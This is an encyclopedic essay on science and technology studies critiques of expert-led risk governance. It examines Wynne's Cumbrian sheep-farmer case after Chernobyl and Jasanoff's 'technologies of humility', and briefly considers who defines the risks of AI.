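# Science and technology studies critiques of expert-led risk governance, applied to AI

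## What the critique is about: experts, risk and the power to define the problem

Science and technology studies (STS) is the social study of how people make scientific knowledge and technology, come to trust them, and use them in government. Its practitioners are mostly sociologists, historians, anthropologists and political scientists, who observe laboratories and advisory committees. Since the 1980s some of them have concentrated on dangerous technologies such as nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and lately on artificial intelligence. They criticise expert-led risk governance, in which technical specialists identify a technology's dangers, measure them and set the limits. Their central charge is that these specialists also decide, often without noticing, which questions count as questions about risk.

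Sheila Jasanoff and Brian Wynne object to a particular picture of the scientific adviser's job, often called "speaking truth to power", in which scientists establish the facts in isolation from politics and then hand them to politicians as a constraint on what they may do. Neither rejects science itself. Jasanoff (2003), a Harvard scholar, wanted new methods to complement risk assessment and other forms of prediction in *Technologies of Humility*. Wynne, an emeritus professor at Lancaster University, can sound hostile to science, as when he called it a "covert and illegitimate mouthpiece for private commercial interests" in *False Dogmas of Science in Understanding, and Practising, the Precautionary Principle* (2019). But in the same lecture he argued that precautionary regulation (stepping in where there is reason to suspect harm, without waiting for certainty) rests on science as much as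 ordinary regulation does, and stimulates new research.

### How conventional risk governance works

Suppose a government wants to regulate an industrial solvent. Its specialists identify a hazard (the solvent damages the liver), estimate the probability and severity of the damage, and propose a limit, such as a maximum concentration in drinking water. Officials then tell the public that water under the limit is safe. Wynne gives the formula behind the estimate as R = p × C, where risk is the probability of an event multiplied by its consequences. An accident with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a hundred people has an expected toll of 0.01 deaths a year, as does an accident with a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing one person, so their risks are equal under the formula. Many people would consider the first accident worse because losing a hundred neighbours at once can destroy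 a village, and no measurement can show that they are mistaken.

STS scholars argue that values enter risk governance when a hazard is identified, before anyone has measured the risk. On the usual account, values enter only later, after specialists have reported the size of the risk, when ministers, who answer to voters, decide how much of it is acceptable. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, which draws on case histories of hazards that regulators were slow to control, accepts that risk assessment can save lives where analysts know the outcomes and the probabilities. It adds that even in those cases, judgements about what is "at risk" involve subjective assumptions and values.

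Jasanoff found the same thing in the work of American advisory committees. To regulate fine particles in the air, a committee has to define "fine". To protect the "maximally exposed person", it has to decide whether that is, say, an adult who works beside the factory or a toddler who plays in the soil next to it. These seemingly technical choices determine whom the limit protects. Someone must also choose how much evidence of harm is enough to act on, which could be anything from reasonable grounds for concern to proof beyond reasonable doubt. The conclusions to the European Environment Agency's collection of cases, *Late lessons from early warnings*, call this a key political decision, since it shifts who bears the harm when the regulator turns out to be wrong.

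STS scholars use the word framing for these early choices, made before anything is measured, about what the problem is and what lies outside it. Jasanoff's simplest example is chemical testing. A programme that tests one chemical at a time, however precise its tests are, yields no information about people who breathe, eat and drink many chemicals at once. *The unravelling of technocratic orthodoxy?* describes a wider frame, in which regulators treat safety as the only legitimate ground for public concern about a technology, and define safety in terms of calculable risk. This frame excludes questions about whether anyone needs the product or who profits from it.

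People who work on computer security, and now on AI, write down part of their framing as a threat model, a description of who or what could cause harm, how, and how severe the harm would be. A bank's threat model might include a thief who emails customers to trick them into revealing their passwords. A careful team working from this model will build good defences against the thief but may have none against a clerk who sells the passwords.

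If risk is framed only as a matter of calculable safety, members of the public who still object after hearing the figures must have misunderstood them. This is the deficit model, the assumption that the public distrusts experts because it lacks information and that supplying the information will cure the distrust. Wynne's 1992 article *Misunderstood misunderstanding* traced the model to an anxiety among scientists and policy makers that the Royal Society's 1985 report on public understanding of science had made plain. The model persisted after his criticism. In *Base Stations and Wireless Networks*, a workgroup report on the radio signals from mobile-phone masts, the experts wrote that "lay audiences need to be educated" about where scientific consensus lies. They may well have been right about the masts, but Wynne's objection is to the model's explanation of distrust. People who receive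 a message about risk also judge the institution that sends it by their past dealings with it, and clearer information about the risk does not change those dealings.

### Risk, uncertainty, ignorance and indeterminacy

Calling something a "risk" implies that somebody knows what might happen and how often. In *Uncertainty and environmental learning*, Wynne (1992) distinguished several conditions that officials tend to group under the word. Andy Stirling, a science policy researcher at the University of Sussex, later developed these distinctions further.

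Risk, in the strict sense, means that analysts know both the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The European Environment Agency's example is asbestos, whose dust has been a known cause of lung disease and cancer since the 1960s. Under uncertainty, analysts know the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. By 1969 British experts could say that antibiotics in animal feed might breed resistant bacteria and so endanger people, but they could not say how likely this was. Under ignorance, analysts do not know some of the possible outcomes. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, were inert in ordinary conditions and less hazardous than the substances they replaced. Before 1974 nobody had proposed how they could destroy ozone in the stratosphere, so no risk assessment could have included this danger.

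Indeterminacy is the hardest of the four to define. Wynne uses the word for situations in which outcomes depend on conditions that nobody controls, and in which experts have forgotten the conditions under which their own knowledge held. For example, scientists used observations of clay soils to predict how quickly radioactive caesium from Chernobyl would stop contaminating sheep in the Cumbrian hills, where the soil is acid peat. Their knowledge was sound for clay, but more research on clay would not have corrected the prediction.

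Both men add another condition, ambiguity, in which people disagree about what the outcomes mean or which of them count as harms. For example, two people can accept every figure about a genetically modified crop and still disagree about whether a farmer's dependence on one seed company is one of its harms.

Stirling's *Politics in the language of uncertainty* uses nuclear power to show why the vocabulary matters. Regulators estimated from models that a given reactor would have a large radioactive release less than once in a million years. After Chernobyl in 1986 and three meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011, Stirling puts the observed rate at worse than once in 4,000 reactor-years. With some 400 reactors in the world, that means a major release somewhere about every ten years. His figure overstates the case a little, since one tsunami caused all three Fukushima meltdowns. Counting Fukushima as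 a single accident lowers the rate to roughly once in 8,000 reactor-years, which is still more than a hundred times the modelled rate. Two accidents are too few to establish a reliable rate, but the gap is too wide to be explained by bad luck alone.

The philosopher Dominic Roser thinks that the line between risk and uncertainty makes no practical difference. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics* summarises his argument that policy-makers nearly always have some probability to hand, and should use even a poor one if it is the best available. He favours precaution anyway. His argument is a good reply to concerns about uncertainty. A nuclear engineer who doubted her model could have offered a less favourable figure with a wide margin of error, which would have served a government better than no figure. The argument is weaker as a reply to concerns about ignorance. A chemist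 in 1970 could have reserved some probability for "a harm that nobody has thought of", but he still would not have known to look at the stratosphere. European food regulators take an intermediate position. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* describes the European Food Safety Authority's category for doubts that assessors consider relevant but cannot include in their overall figure.

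Some expert bodies have been uncomfortable with the idea of "unknown unknowns". Wynne reproduces an exchange from a public meeting in London in 2001, at which a questioner from a government biotechnology commission asked the chair of the committee on releases of genetically modified organisms about them. The chair asked which unknowns, and was told that nobody could specify them in advance. The chair then refused to add any warning to the committee's advice, saying that scientists had to be specific and could not proceed on "imaginings from some fevered brow".

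Wynne presents this as a failure to understand the question, but the chair had a point. If a committee counts unspecified harms against one crop, it has to count them against every crop, and then they no longer help it choose. The European Environment Agency's solution is to look for properties that would make any surprise worse. CFCs, for example, lasted a long time in the environment and spread all over the planet. Enough was known about both properties at the outset to serve as a warning, even though nobody was thinking about the ozone layer.

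### Three objections that need different evidence

Critics of expert-led governance often make three objections together. One is that experts get facts wrong, which the reactor figures and many other cases support. But this objection alone is a weak argument against leaving experts in charge, because correcting factual errors takes better science, which experts are usually best placed to provide.

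Experts can also answer their questions correctly but choose the wrong ones. British vets identified BSE, or "mad cow disease", in 1986. Officials believed that cows did not pass it to their calves, but research to check this began only in 1989, and eventually showed that they did. In the meantime, according to the European Environment Agency, the government kept reassuring the public by citing a lack of evidence, when no one was looking for any. Better laboratory technique would not have solved this, because the problem was the choice of questions. STS scholars therefore want people from other disciplines, and people with no scientific credentials, to help choose them.

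Even if experts have the facts right and have asked everything worth asking, it does not follow that they may decide for everyone else. The owner of an incinerator may consider a one in a million yearly chance of death trivial while the families downwind consider it intolerable, and neither side has made a scientific error. The dispute is about who has the authority to decide. Stirling (2016) considers this the central issue, arguing that the dominant issues in more than a century of technology governance concern the effects of power, not the calculation of probabilities. Elsewhere, Stirling concludes that experts should resist the pressure to present one definitive interpretation and should leave decision-makers accountable for the decision.

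Evidence for one of these objections does not support the others. If experts forecast extremely well, that answers the objection about facts but not the one about authority. A community can also have the right to decide and still base its decision on a false belief about the hazard. Much bad argument, by both critics and defenders of experts, comes from proving one of these points and claiming another.

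### Who defines the risks of AI

Two research fields study what can go wrong with AI. AI safety aims to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including misuse (such as a terrorist getting a model's help with a weapon) and loss of human control over the systems. AI ethics studies the harms, injustices and power relations of AI systems in use, such as a recruitment program that marks down women's applications. The fields overlap, but they have competed for money and official attention. *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 commentary in *Science*, was early to object to the questions being asked. It argued that companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products, and that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate without a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around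 it.

The companies that build the most capable models set many of the priorities in AI risk governance, partly through frontier safety frameworks, their published policies on which capabilities call for which safeguards. This is not unique to AI. Jasanoff observed in 2003 that industrial societies often leave safety studies of new technologies to the producers. Government institutes also influence priorities by choosing what to test models for. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, grew out of a taskforce to which the government gave £100 million in 2023. Scientific panels also play a role, including the expert group behind the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. Nearly everyone in these bodies who decides what counts as a serious AI risk holds their position because of technical or policy expertise.

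Three positions on this arrangement have emerged. STS critics hold that the people who build and evaluate AI have defined its dangers too much in their own terms, and that those who will live with the results should help define those dangers. Defenders of expert-led governance answer that people who understand severe technical dangers should manage them, and that wide participation can cause unacceptable delays and errors. A number of AI safety researchers object to being cast as the establishment, since for years they were dissenters whom mainstream machine learning experts ignored or mocked.

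The disagreement comes down to four questions, on which there is now some evidence. Can AI developers govern themselves when they profit from the technology whose dangers they assess? Do their threat models leave out important harms? What do people subject to AI systems, such as workers and benefit claimants, know about those systems that experts do not? And when a government or company consults the public, does the consultation change what it decides?

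## The Cumbrian sheep farmers and the case for lay knowledge

In May 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium from Chernobyl on the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, where many people raise sheep for a living. Government scientists told the farmers how long the contamination would last and what to do about it, but much of what they said was wrong. Wynne studied the episode through interviews, and his article *Misunderstood misunderstanding* made it a standard case in STS for lay knowledge, which is what people know from living or working with something, without formal credentials in the relevant science.

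He draws three conclusions from it. The farmers knew things that the scientists needed to know. They judged scientific claims by the past conduct of the institutions that made them. They also resented the assumptions about who they were in the official advice. The evidence for these conclusions is uneven. Some later writers have added their own claim that the farmers foresaw how long the caesium would stay.

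### The three-week ban

On 6 May, four days after the cloud arrived, the Environment Secretary, Kenneth Baker, told Parliament that its effects "have already been assessed" and that none was a risk to health (Hansard, 1986). A week later the Ministry of Agriculture found 1,500 becquerels of radioactive caesium per kilogram in lamb from the Cumbrian fells, the area's high open hills. (A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.) That was 50% above the official action level of 1,000 (Nisbet, 2026, *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*). The minister later explained that the ministry had held back because these lambs would not reach the market until the autumn (Hansard, 27 June 1986). In early June the ministry still said that "no specific action is required at present" (Hansard, *Written Answers To Questions*, 1986). Then, in the middle of the month, tests found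 contaminated lambs that were already going to market.

On 20 June Michael Jopling, the Minister of Agriculture, banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in south-west Cumbria and parts of north Wales for 21 days. He spoke of an "expected fall in levels" (Hansard, 20 June 1986). Wynne explains that the farmers could tolerate a three-week ban because few hill lambs are ready for sale before late August.

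The government extended the ban in two steps. On 3 July 1986, according to that day's Hansard, Jopling freed 549 Cumbrian holdings with sheep and kept the others under restriction for three more weeks. On 24 July, Hansard shows, he freed another 150 and named no end date for the rest. Wynne instead writes that the government extended the ban indefinitely when the original three weeks ran out.

Wynne's farm numbers also need some correction. He says the restrictions in Cumbria originally covered about 500 farms, falling to 150 within three months. But Jopling freed more than 500 farms on 3 July alone, and Nisbet counts 1,670 English farms under the first order. Wynne's figure of 150 looks about right, because the two July orders released roughly 1,480 holdings, counting those without sheep, which would leave a little under 200.

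A few of these farms stayed under restriction for 26 years. In March 2012 Wearne (2012), a Food Standards Agency director, reported in *The Removal of Post-Chernobyl Sheep Controls* that 8 farms in Cumbria and 327 in north Wales were still restricted, out of 9,800 holdings across the UK at the start. The last controls ended on 1 June 2012, according to the Food Standards Agency's *Post-Chernobyl monitoring and controls survey reports*.

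### Clay and peat

The scientists were right that lambs excrete caesium quickly. The amount in a lamb's meat halves about every 12 days, so three weeks is enough to bring meat at 3,300 becquerels per kilogram down to the action level of 1,000, as long as the lamb eats clean grass during that time.

The scientists were wrong about the grass because their model came from observations of alkaline clay soils. In those soils, rain washes the caesium off the leaves and into the ground, where clay particles bind it chemically so that roots cannot take it up. New grass is therefore uncontaminated, and the lambs receive a single dose, which they excrete.

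The fells instead have acid peat, where caesium stays chemically mobile. Each year, roots draw it up into the new grass, which lambs then eat. Radioactive decay reduced the contamination only slowly, since caesium-137, the longer-lived of the two forms in the fallout, takes about 30 years to lose half its radioactivity. According to Wynne, scientists who studied upland peat before 1986 had examined only physical properties such as erosion, not whether caesium would remain available to plants.

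It took about two years for the mistake to become clear. Wynne says the scientists kept believing through the summer of 1986 that levels would soon drop, and that they did not admit a serious error. By February 1988 the ministry had become more careful. When asked how long the caesium would stay available to plants, a junior minister told the Commons he was "not willing to make any predictions" before seeing new research (Hansard, 1988). A farmers' union representative had told Wynne's interviewers that when a scientist says he doesn't know, "perhaps there's hope for the future".

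### What the farmers knew

The clearest example of useful lay knowledge in the case is what the farmers knew about grazing. Officials advised them to keep their lambs a little longer on the cleaner valley pastures so that the caesium in the meat would fall. The advice made sense as chemistry, but a hill farm has very little valley grass, and the farmer has to keep selling lambs to leave enough grass for the rest. One farmer said that if all the lambs were held back, the valley would "be reduced to a desert in days". The damage would also affect breeding, so a farmer who followed the advice stood to lose some of next year's lambs as well. Another farmer recalled an official who mentioned straw as feed, and said he had never heard of a sheep that would even look at it.

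Some farmers waited, as the scientists advised. The contamination stayed high, and these farmers lost their compensation because they had not sold within the required period. Farmers who sold instead also lost money. Under a scheme that began in August, they could sell contaminated lambs marked with paint, but nobody could slaughter a marked lamb until its caesium level had fallen. The price of marked lambs collapsed. Many lowland farmers bought them cheaply, let the caesium clear on their own pastures, and sold them at a large profit.

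Wynne's other main example is an experiment with bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium. Scientists spread it on hillside plots at different concentrations, fenced sheep into each plot, and compared them with sheep on untreated ground. The farmers warned that fell sheep, which are used to roaming open land, would lose condition behind a fence and ruin the experiment. Wynne says the scientists ignored the warning and later quietly abandoned the work for the reason the farmers had given.

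This example is weaker than Wynne makes it sound. In a footnote he mentions that the scientists published a paper on the treatment in 1989 that acknowledged the weight loss but suggested that the bentonite itself might have caused it. He complains that they overlooked the fences. The untreated plots should settle the question. If the sheep there lost as much weight as the others, the fences were probably to blame, and if they stayed healthy, the bentonite was, but Wynne does not report how they fared. The farmers' objection was sensible, and anyone designing the trial should have wanted to hear it, but his article does not establish that they were right about the cause.

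This knowledge concerned pasture, animals and prices, which the official plan depended on but the officials did not know well. It was not a rival theory of caesium. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans later reinterpreted the case, arguing that the farmers were themselves experts without formal qualifications.

### Why the farmers suspected Sellafield

Sellafield, a complex on the Cumbrian coast that stores and reprocesses nuclear fuel, lies very close to the fells that stayed under restriction. In 1957, when the site was called Windscale, a reactor there caught fire and sent radioactive iodine and caesium over much the same ground. Many farmers told Wynne's interviewers that the caesium in their sheep had come from Sellafield.

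Government scientists had a good argument against this. Nuclear fuel produces caesium-137, which has a half-life of 30 years, and caesium-134, which has a half-life of about two years. (Wynne's paper wrongly gives less than one.) The older the material, the higher its ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134. The ratio was about 2 to 1 in fresh fallout from Chernobyl and about 10 to 1 in material from Sellafield, where fuel usually sat for several years before reprocessing. Jopling relied on this difference when he told Parliament on 20 June that the ratio in the lambs was characteristic of Chernobyl and had nothing to do with Sellafield.

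Officials later admitted that only about half of the observed caesium had come from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including the 1957 fire and fallout from nuclear weapons tests. Wynne rightly treats this as a retreat from the earlier certainty, but Jopling's statement and the later admission may both be true. Jopling was speaking of lambs that had just been grazing on freshly contaminated grass. Wynne does not specify whether the 50% refers to lambs, grass or soil, and soil would also hold caesium that had fallen over the previous thirty years.

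So the farmer who told the interviewers "I still think it was here before" was at least partly right. The admission does not show that Sellafield was the real source of the trouble, though some retellings say it does. Not all the farmers' inferences were good, either. One farmer pointed out that steam from the Sellafield cooling towers hits the fells just where the radioactive hot spots were. Wynne notes in the farmer's defence that scientists recognised that low cloud and mist can deposit radioactive material directly on hillsides, but he concedes that some of the connections farmers drew may not have made scientific sense.

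Wynne is more interested in how the farmers reasoned. When his interviewers asked them why they doubted the isotope evidence, many talked about the secrecy after the 1957 fire. He did not see this as an answer at first, but came to think it was one, because the same authorities had misled people before. Farmers had poured away contaminated milk for weeks in 1957, and some still wondered what they had drunk before anyone warned them. The farmers had also just heard experts confidently say that Chernobyl would have no effect, and then that the effect would be brief.

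The ministry's conduct after Chernobyl made things worse. Farmers asked for caesium measurements taken on the fell tops before the accident, which would have tested the claim that there had been no significant contamination until then. The ministry first referred them to a document with only later data, and then to older data from the coastal lowlands. The farmers concluded that officials were either hiding the figures or had never collected any. Nisbet's account supports the second possibility, since she writes that nobody had taken historic measurements in the nearby uplands.

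The farmers' distrust was reasonable, and a history of secrecy is a good reason to ask for an independent measurement. But that history did not establish where the caesium came from. Clearer explanations of isotope ratios, which the deficit model recommends, would not have removed the distrust.

### The picture of the farmer in the advice

Wynne thinks trust itself needs explaining, and that it depends on people's relationships and identities. The hill farmers saw themselves as specialists in a difficult craft learned from their parents, but official advice treated them as operators of standard units. "They think a farm is a farm and a ewe is a ewe," one of them complained. The scientists averaged contamination over areas so large that differences between farms in one valley disappeared, although conditions could vary even within a farm. Anyone selling sheep had to give the ministry at least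 five days' notice and name the market, whereas a hill farmer normally decides when to sell by watching prices, pasture and the condition of his animals.

Wynne argues that by speaking with so much certainty, the scientists implied that farmers could not cope with uncertainty, even though coping with it was most of their job.

The farmers also had divided loyalties. Many had relatives or neighbours who worked at Sellafield and needed to believe that it was well run, so they kept their suspicions out of media interviews. Wynne uses this to explain why public opinion can seem to change suddenly. People who had silently accepted official reassurance may have doubted it for years, and a small push was enough to make them say so. An opinion survey might have recorded them as "don't knows".

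Wynne's account is perceptive, but it is hard to test because it fits contradictory accusations equally well. Some farmers accused the scientists of knowing all along that the contamination would last, and others accused them of being too arrogant to admit that they did not know. Wynne notes the contradiction and says that both accusations served to defend the farmers' identity.

Better evidence comes from comparing how the farmers saw two groups of scientists. The Institute of Terrestrial Ecology had a laboratory in south Cumbria, and its scientists soon gained a reputation among the farmers for being open about uncertainty and willing to listen. Nisbet confirms that farmers distinguished sharply between the institute and the ministry. Ignorance of science does not easily explain why the same people trusted one group of scientists and not the other during the same crisis. The institute's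 scientists also lived in the area, however, so their candour may not be the only reason farmers trusted them.

### When the experts and farmers cooperated

Nisbet's history continues where Wynne's article stops. Farmers helped the teams that came to measure their sheep and discussed the results with them. They widely accepted whole-flock surveys as a way to get a farm permanently released from restrictions. The official scheme was always meant to protect consumers, and it seems to have done so well. In 1989 inspectors measured more than 11,000 carcasses at slaughterhouses and found none above the action level. The damage fell on the farmers, whose working year the original plan had not taken into account.

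Cooperation did not always produce a better policy. In 1997 scientists from the National Radiological Protection Board, a public body, asked farmers and others about alternatives to the controls, such as improving the upland pasture or dosing sheep with Prussian blue, a compound that reduces the caesium they absorb. Farmers or other groups rejected many of these, partly because such treatments would hurt upland lamb's image as a natural product, and the restrictions stayed in place.

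The controls ended after the Food Standards Agency changed the question it asked. Until then, officials had asked whether a given sheep was above 1,000 becquerels per kilogram. Wearne explains that this limit had never marked the point above which meat was unsafe to eat. The agency now estimated the radiation dose to a person who regularly ate a lot of lamb from the affected farms, and found it was at most 0.21 millisieverts a year, compared with a reference level of 1. On that measure, the controls no longer achieved anything useful. Some farmers, mostly Welsh, still opposed lifting them. They accepted that the meat was safe but feared that shoppers would not, and that the reputation of Welsh lamb would suffer. Wearne wrote that the agency had received no negative comments from consumers, although the controls were still in force when he wrote.

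### What the interviews can support

Wynne's team conducted over 50 interviews of one to two hours each, and returned to some people to see whether their beliefs had changed. Peter and Jean Williams did most of the interviews, with Wynne present at about a dozen. The team also attended public meetings and markets. This is a good way to learn how people reason, but not how common that reasoning is. Wynne writes of "many" or "most" farmers without giving counts.

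Wynne also studied an unusual place, since few farming communities live beside a nuclear complex with a history of concealment. Wales had three times as many farms under restriction as England but had no equivalent of the Windscale fire. Interviews in Wales could have shown how much of the distrust dated from 1957 and how much from the summer of 1986, but the article contains none. Nisbet's endorsement of Wynne's account lends it some support because she works in radiation protection, but she relies largely on his work for how the farmers felt in the early years.

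In *Woolly thinking in the field* (1996), a hostile Times Higher Education review of a book that Wynne co-edited, the biologist Lewis Wolpert asked why there were no interviews with scientists, and whether the affair was "much more than a typical local authority conflict". He was wrong about the interviews, at least for the original study, since a note in Wynne's 1992 article lists scientists and ministry officials among the people his team interviewed. But the article quotes farmers at length and never quotes a government scientist explaining why the clay model seemed reasonable. Wynne could happily accept the comparison to a local authority conflict, because his account applies more widely if residents commonly meet officials who will not listen.

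Durant (2008) makes a more searching objection. He argues that work like Wynne's removes the gap in understanding between experts and the public but creates another, in which lay people can reflect on their own position and experts cannot. Wynne replied in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?* (2008), but his earlier article gives grounds for the criticism. In it he claims that the farmers showed this capacity and the scientists did not, then adds that scientists can reflect on their work when criticism forces them to. The institute in south Cumbria fits the first claim badly.

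The evidence also has a selection problem. *Making systematic sense of public discontents with expert knowledge* describes how researchers came to favour cases in which local people proved more sensitive to local realities than the experts. These cases show that experts can miss what local people know, but they cannot show how often this happens or how often local people are wrong.

### Did the farmers foresee it?

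Some writers retell the case as a forecasting contest. Waldman, who wants to draw lessons for AI governance, writes in *The Physicist and the Shepherd* that the physicists predicted no more than three weeks of contamination while the farmers "predicted years, if not a decade". He concludes that the farmers were right.

Wynne's article reports no such prediction. The closest thing is farmers' accusation that scientists "knew all along" that the high levels would last, which they made after the levels had already lasted. Other remarks suggest that farmers did not foresee this. One farmer's theory was "we don't know", and he thought the scientists should have kept quiet and waited. Nisbet quotes a Welsh farmer who told the BBC that he and others "were told, and presumed" that it would all be over in weeks or months. By early 1988 a landowners' group in north Wales was claiming that restrictions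 might have to last 30 years, according to Hansard (1988), but by then it was obvious that the official forecast had failed.

Some people did expect the contamination to last. On the day Jopling announced the ban, the opposition MP Brynmor John told the Commons he understood that it might "continue for many years", but did not say who had told him. Some ecologists later told Wynne's team that they had known the caesium would persist and had warned the government, but that advisers who thought like physicists had ignored them. Wynne treats this claim cautiously, calling the question of what the authorities knew "extremely complex". People also tend to overestimate in hindsight how much they foresaw.

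If the ecologists' account is accurate, other scientists already knew enough to correct the three-week forecast, and the government needed to consult them. It needed the farmers, though, to tell it that lambs could not simply wait in the valley until the caesium was gone.

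## Jasanoff's technologies of humility

In the Cumbrian case, officials failed to ask people who could have helped them. Jasanoff's *Technologies of Humility* (*Minerva*, 2003) is about getting institutions to ask such people routinely. Her "technologies" are methods, or "institutionalized habits of thought", for dealing with what is unknown, ambiguous or beyond anyone's control.

### The post-war bargain

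Jasanoff begins with what Americans came to call the "social contract for science", an agreement between scientists and their government. In 1945 Vannevar Bush, an engineer and presidential adviser, proposed in *Science – The Endless Frontier* that the government should keep funding science in peacetime but let scientists choose their own aims and judge one another's work. In return, the country would get discoveries, trained people and, eventually, useful technology. Policy makers imagined a pipeline from university laboratories to the shops, and assumed that the market would keep it flowing.

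The contract did not cover what Jasanoff calls regulatory science, the science that governments increasingly needed for their own decisions, such as how much of a pesticide to allow in food. When manufacturers do this work, regulators get only the information they think to ask for. Regulators noticed how little anyone knew about the long-term effects of many hazardous chemicals only after disasters involving dioxin, PCBs and methyl isocyanate.

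Officials nevertheless defended regulatory science as if it were university research, by pointing out that it had passed peer review. After studying advisory committees, Jasanoff came to think that their authority depends on other things, such as whether members are honest and representative, work openly, and answer to the courts and the public. Meanwhile, allegations of fraud in the 1980s weakened scientists' claim to police themselves. In the most notorious case, Congress and the FBI investigated alleged misconduct in the laboratory of Nobel laureate David Baltimore, and he and his colleagues spent years clearing their names.

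In her Holberg Prize lecture, *Democracy in an Unknowable World*, Jasanoff (2022) said that the old arrangement, in which scientists spoke truth to power and politicians used that truth to govern well, no longer held. Scientists felt betrayed by people who refused Covid vaccines. Republicans grew more suspicious that science had taken sides when Democrats celebrated Joe Biden's election as a victory for science.

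### What prediction leaves out

Jasanoff calls risk assessment, cost-benefit analysis and climate modelling "technologies of hubris". Despite the harsh name, she wants governments to keep using these methods, but she makes three criticisms of them.

One weakness of expert-led risk assessment is that analysts concentrate on what they already know how to measure, so well-defined short-term risks get more attention than vague long-term ones. Their technical skill makes the result look complete. A regulator who receives two hundred pages on whether a solvent damages the liver may not notice that nobody tested its effect on the nerves.

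She also thinks these methods close off political debate. A woman who opposes a dam because it would flood her family's village has to restate her objection in the language of cost-benefit analysis, perhaps as the market value of some houses, or the analysts will leave it out. The experts decide where objective analysis stops and politics starts, and outsiders seldom get to dispute that decision. Sociologists use the term boundary work for the way a group marks off its own knowledge as science and its rivals' as something else.

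Her last complaint is that experts can refine a method for decades without questioning the assumptions behind it. For example, toxicologists have made single-chemical testing far more precise without making it any better suited to mixtures. Jasanoff's other example is the 1984 disaster at Bhopal, India, when a chemical factory of American design released methyl isocyanate gas and killed thousands of people. The international chemical industry responded by improving its internal accounting and risk communication. But according to Jasanoff, nobody developed a method for assessing what can go wrong when a company moves a hazardous process to a country where people run factories very differently. She gives no source for this claim, which would be hard to prove about a worldwide industry.

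This last complaint is the most serious of the three because the other two have partial remedies. Analysts can account for some of what they have not measured by widening their margins of error, and a villager who fails to persuade the analysts can still lobby her member of parliament. But a toxicologist cannot learn about mixtures of chemicals by widening the margin of error on a single one.

Climate modelling is an odd choice for the list. Modellers usually publish ranges, and they have warned governments more often than they have reassured them. In her 2022 lecture, Jasanoff herself criticised Congress for failing to act on climate change. She called it a scientifically well-established threat to humanity, and part of the evidence for that threat comes from climate models.

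### Four questions about a sterile seed

Jasanoff proposes four "focal points" for the new methods, each with a question: framing (what is the purpose?), vulnerability (who will be hurt?), distribution (who benefits?) and learning (how can we know?). She does not apply all four to any single case, but one of her examples has enough detail to try all four.

In 1998 Delta and Pine Land, a small cotton seed company, patented a way to make crops produce sterile seed. Farmers would have to buy new seed each year instead of replanting part of the harvest, which would protect biotechnology companies' intellectual property. The seed was still years from the market when rumours spread that Monsanto would buy the company. An activist group, the Rural Advancement Foundation International (RAFI), named the technique the "Terminator gene" after the film, found allies such as the Rockefeller Foundation,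 and campaigned until Monsanto backed down.

The first issue is framing, which here concerns what the sterile seed was for. A regulator would usually check whether the crop was toxic and whether it might spread into the wild. Sterile seed could do unusually well on the second test, because it does not grow. But its purpose was to stop farmers from reusing it, and a regulator who considers only safety never has to discuss whether that is a good purpose. Jasanoff observes that few governments have any systematic way to revise the question they started with. She has made a similar complaint about the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 to propose rules for their own research. A government that wanted to be able to revise its question could publish it before commissioning an assessment and invite farmers and others to object.

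Risk analysts usually define vulnerability by biology, sorting people into groups such as children or the genetically predisposed. These groups don't identify the people whom sterile seed would hurt. A farmer who saves seed because she has no cash at planting time, or who swaps it with her neighbours, could lose her next crop, while one who already buys new seed every year would lose little. Jasanoff wants people like the first farmer to help analyse their own vulnerability, since it depends on history, place and social ties that they know better than the analyst does. The same was true of the Cumbrian hill farmers, whose vulnerability depended partly on a shortage of valley grass that radiation monitors could not measure.

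The distribution of benefits is hard to predict. Seed companies would clearly have gained, but farmers might have gained too if the companies had used the extra income to breed better varieties. Jasanoff complains that governments rarely study such questions. Europe briefly considered a "fourth hurdle" for biotechnology, an assessment of its social and economic effects, and then abandoned it. In 1995 the US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which arguably should have done such work. Jasanoff doesn't consider ethics committees a substitute, because governments often bring them in at the end to reassure the public. She wants the discussion of who gains and loses to begin while researchers can still change the design.

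On learning, Jasanoff argues that people draw different lessons from the same failure. Monsanto's managers might have concluded that they needed better publicity, RAFI's activists that the company had tried to take away a right, and a plant breeder that a useful tool had been abandoned because of its frightening name. An agency following Jasanoff's advice would collect these explanations and compare their strengths and weaknesses before adopting one. She is vaguer here than on her other points. She wants societies to design "avenues" for this kind of reflection, but does not say who would make the comparison or what should happen if they could not agree.

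### Why inviting the public is not enough

Jasanoff thinks that opening up expert committees should be standard practice, but she warns that it will not make decisions democratic. People may lack the knowledge or money to take part, or may be consulted only after officials have settled on a preferred option. If officials will only hear objections about risk, a farmer who thinks the whole product is a bad idea has no way to say so.

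Openness can also make a dispute worse. In 1998 Senator Richard Shelby, an Alabama Republican, added a last-minute amendment to a spending bill that gave the public access to data from publicly funded research. His immediate target was the Six Cities Study, in which Harvard researchers had examined the health effects of fine particles in the air. The Environmental Protection Agency had used it to support a strict new air standard the year before, and the amendment let anyone who disliked the standard look for weaknesses in the study. The Clinton administration then narrowed the rule to research that the government had used in making policy. Jasanoff says research has consistently shown that transparency can inflame controversy, with each side picking apart the other's position instead of deliberating. There is still a good case for publishing such data, since outsiders sometimes find real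 errors.

Jasanoff expects participation to go better when people discuss the four focal points, because they will argue openly about purposes and values. She offers no case in which this happened. She calls the four points "pebbles thrown into a pond", with "untested force", and admits that they may not be enough to change institutions. RAFI's success also gives her little support, because the activists stopped the seed with a clever name and powerful allies, and she treats their campaign as what happens when official processes fail.

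### The theory behind the proposal

Jasanoff's proposal draws on what she calls co-production, the idea that people make knowledge about the world and build their social order at the same time, and that each shapes the other. For example, social scientists had to define and count unemployment before governments could try to manage it. A statistician counting the unemployed has to decide whether to include a mother looking for two days' work a week. Once the government pays benefits on that basis, the decision affects how she lives and perhaps how she thinks of herself.

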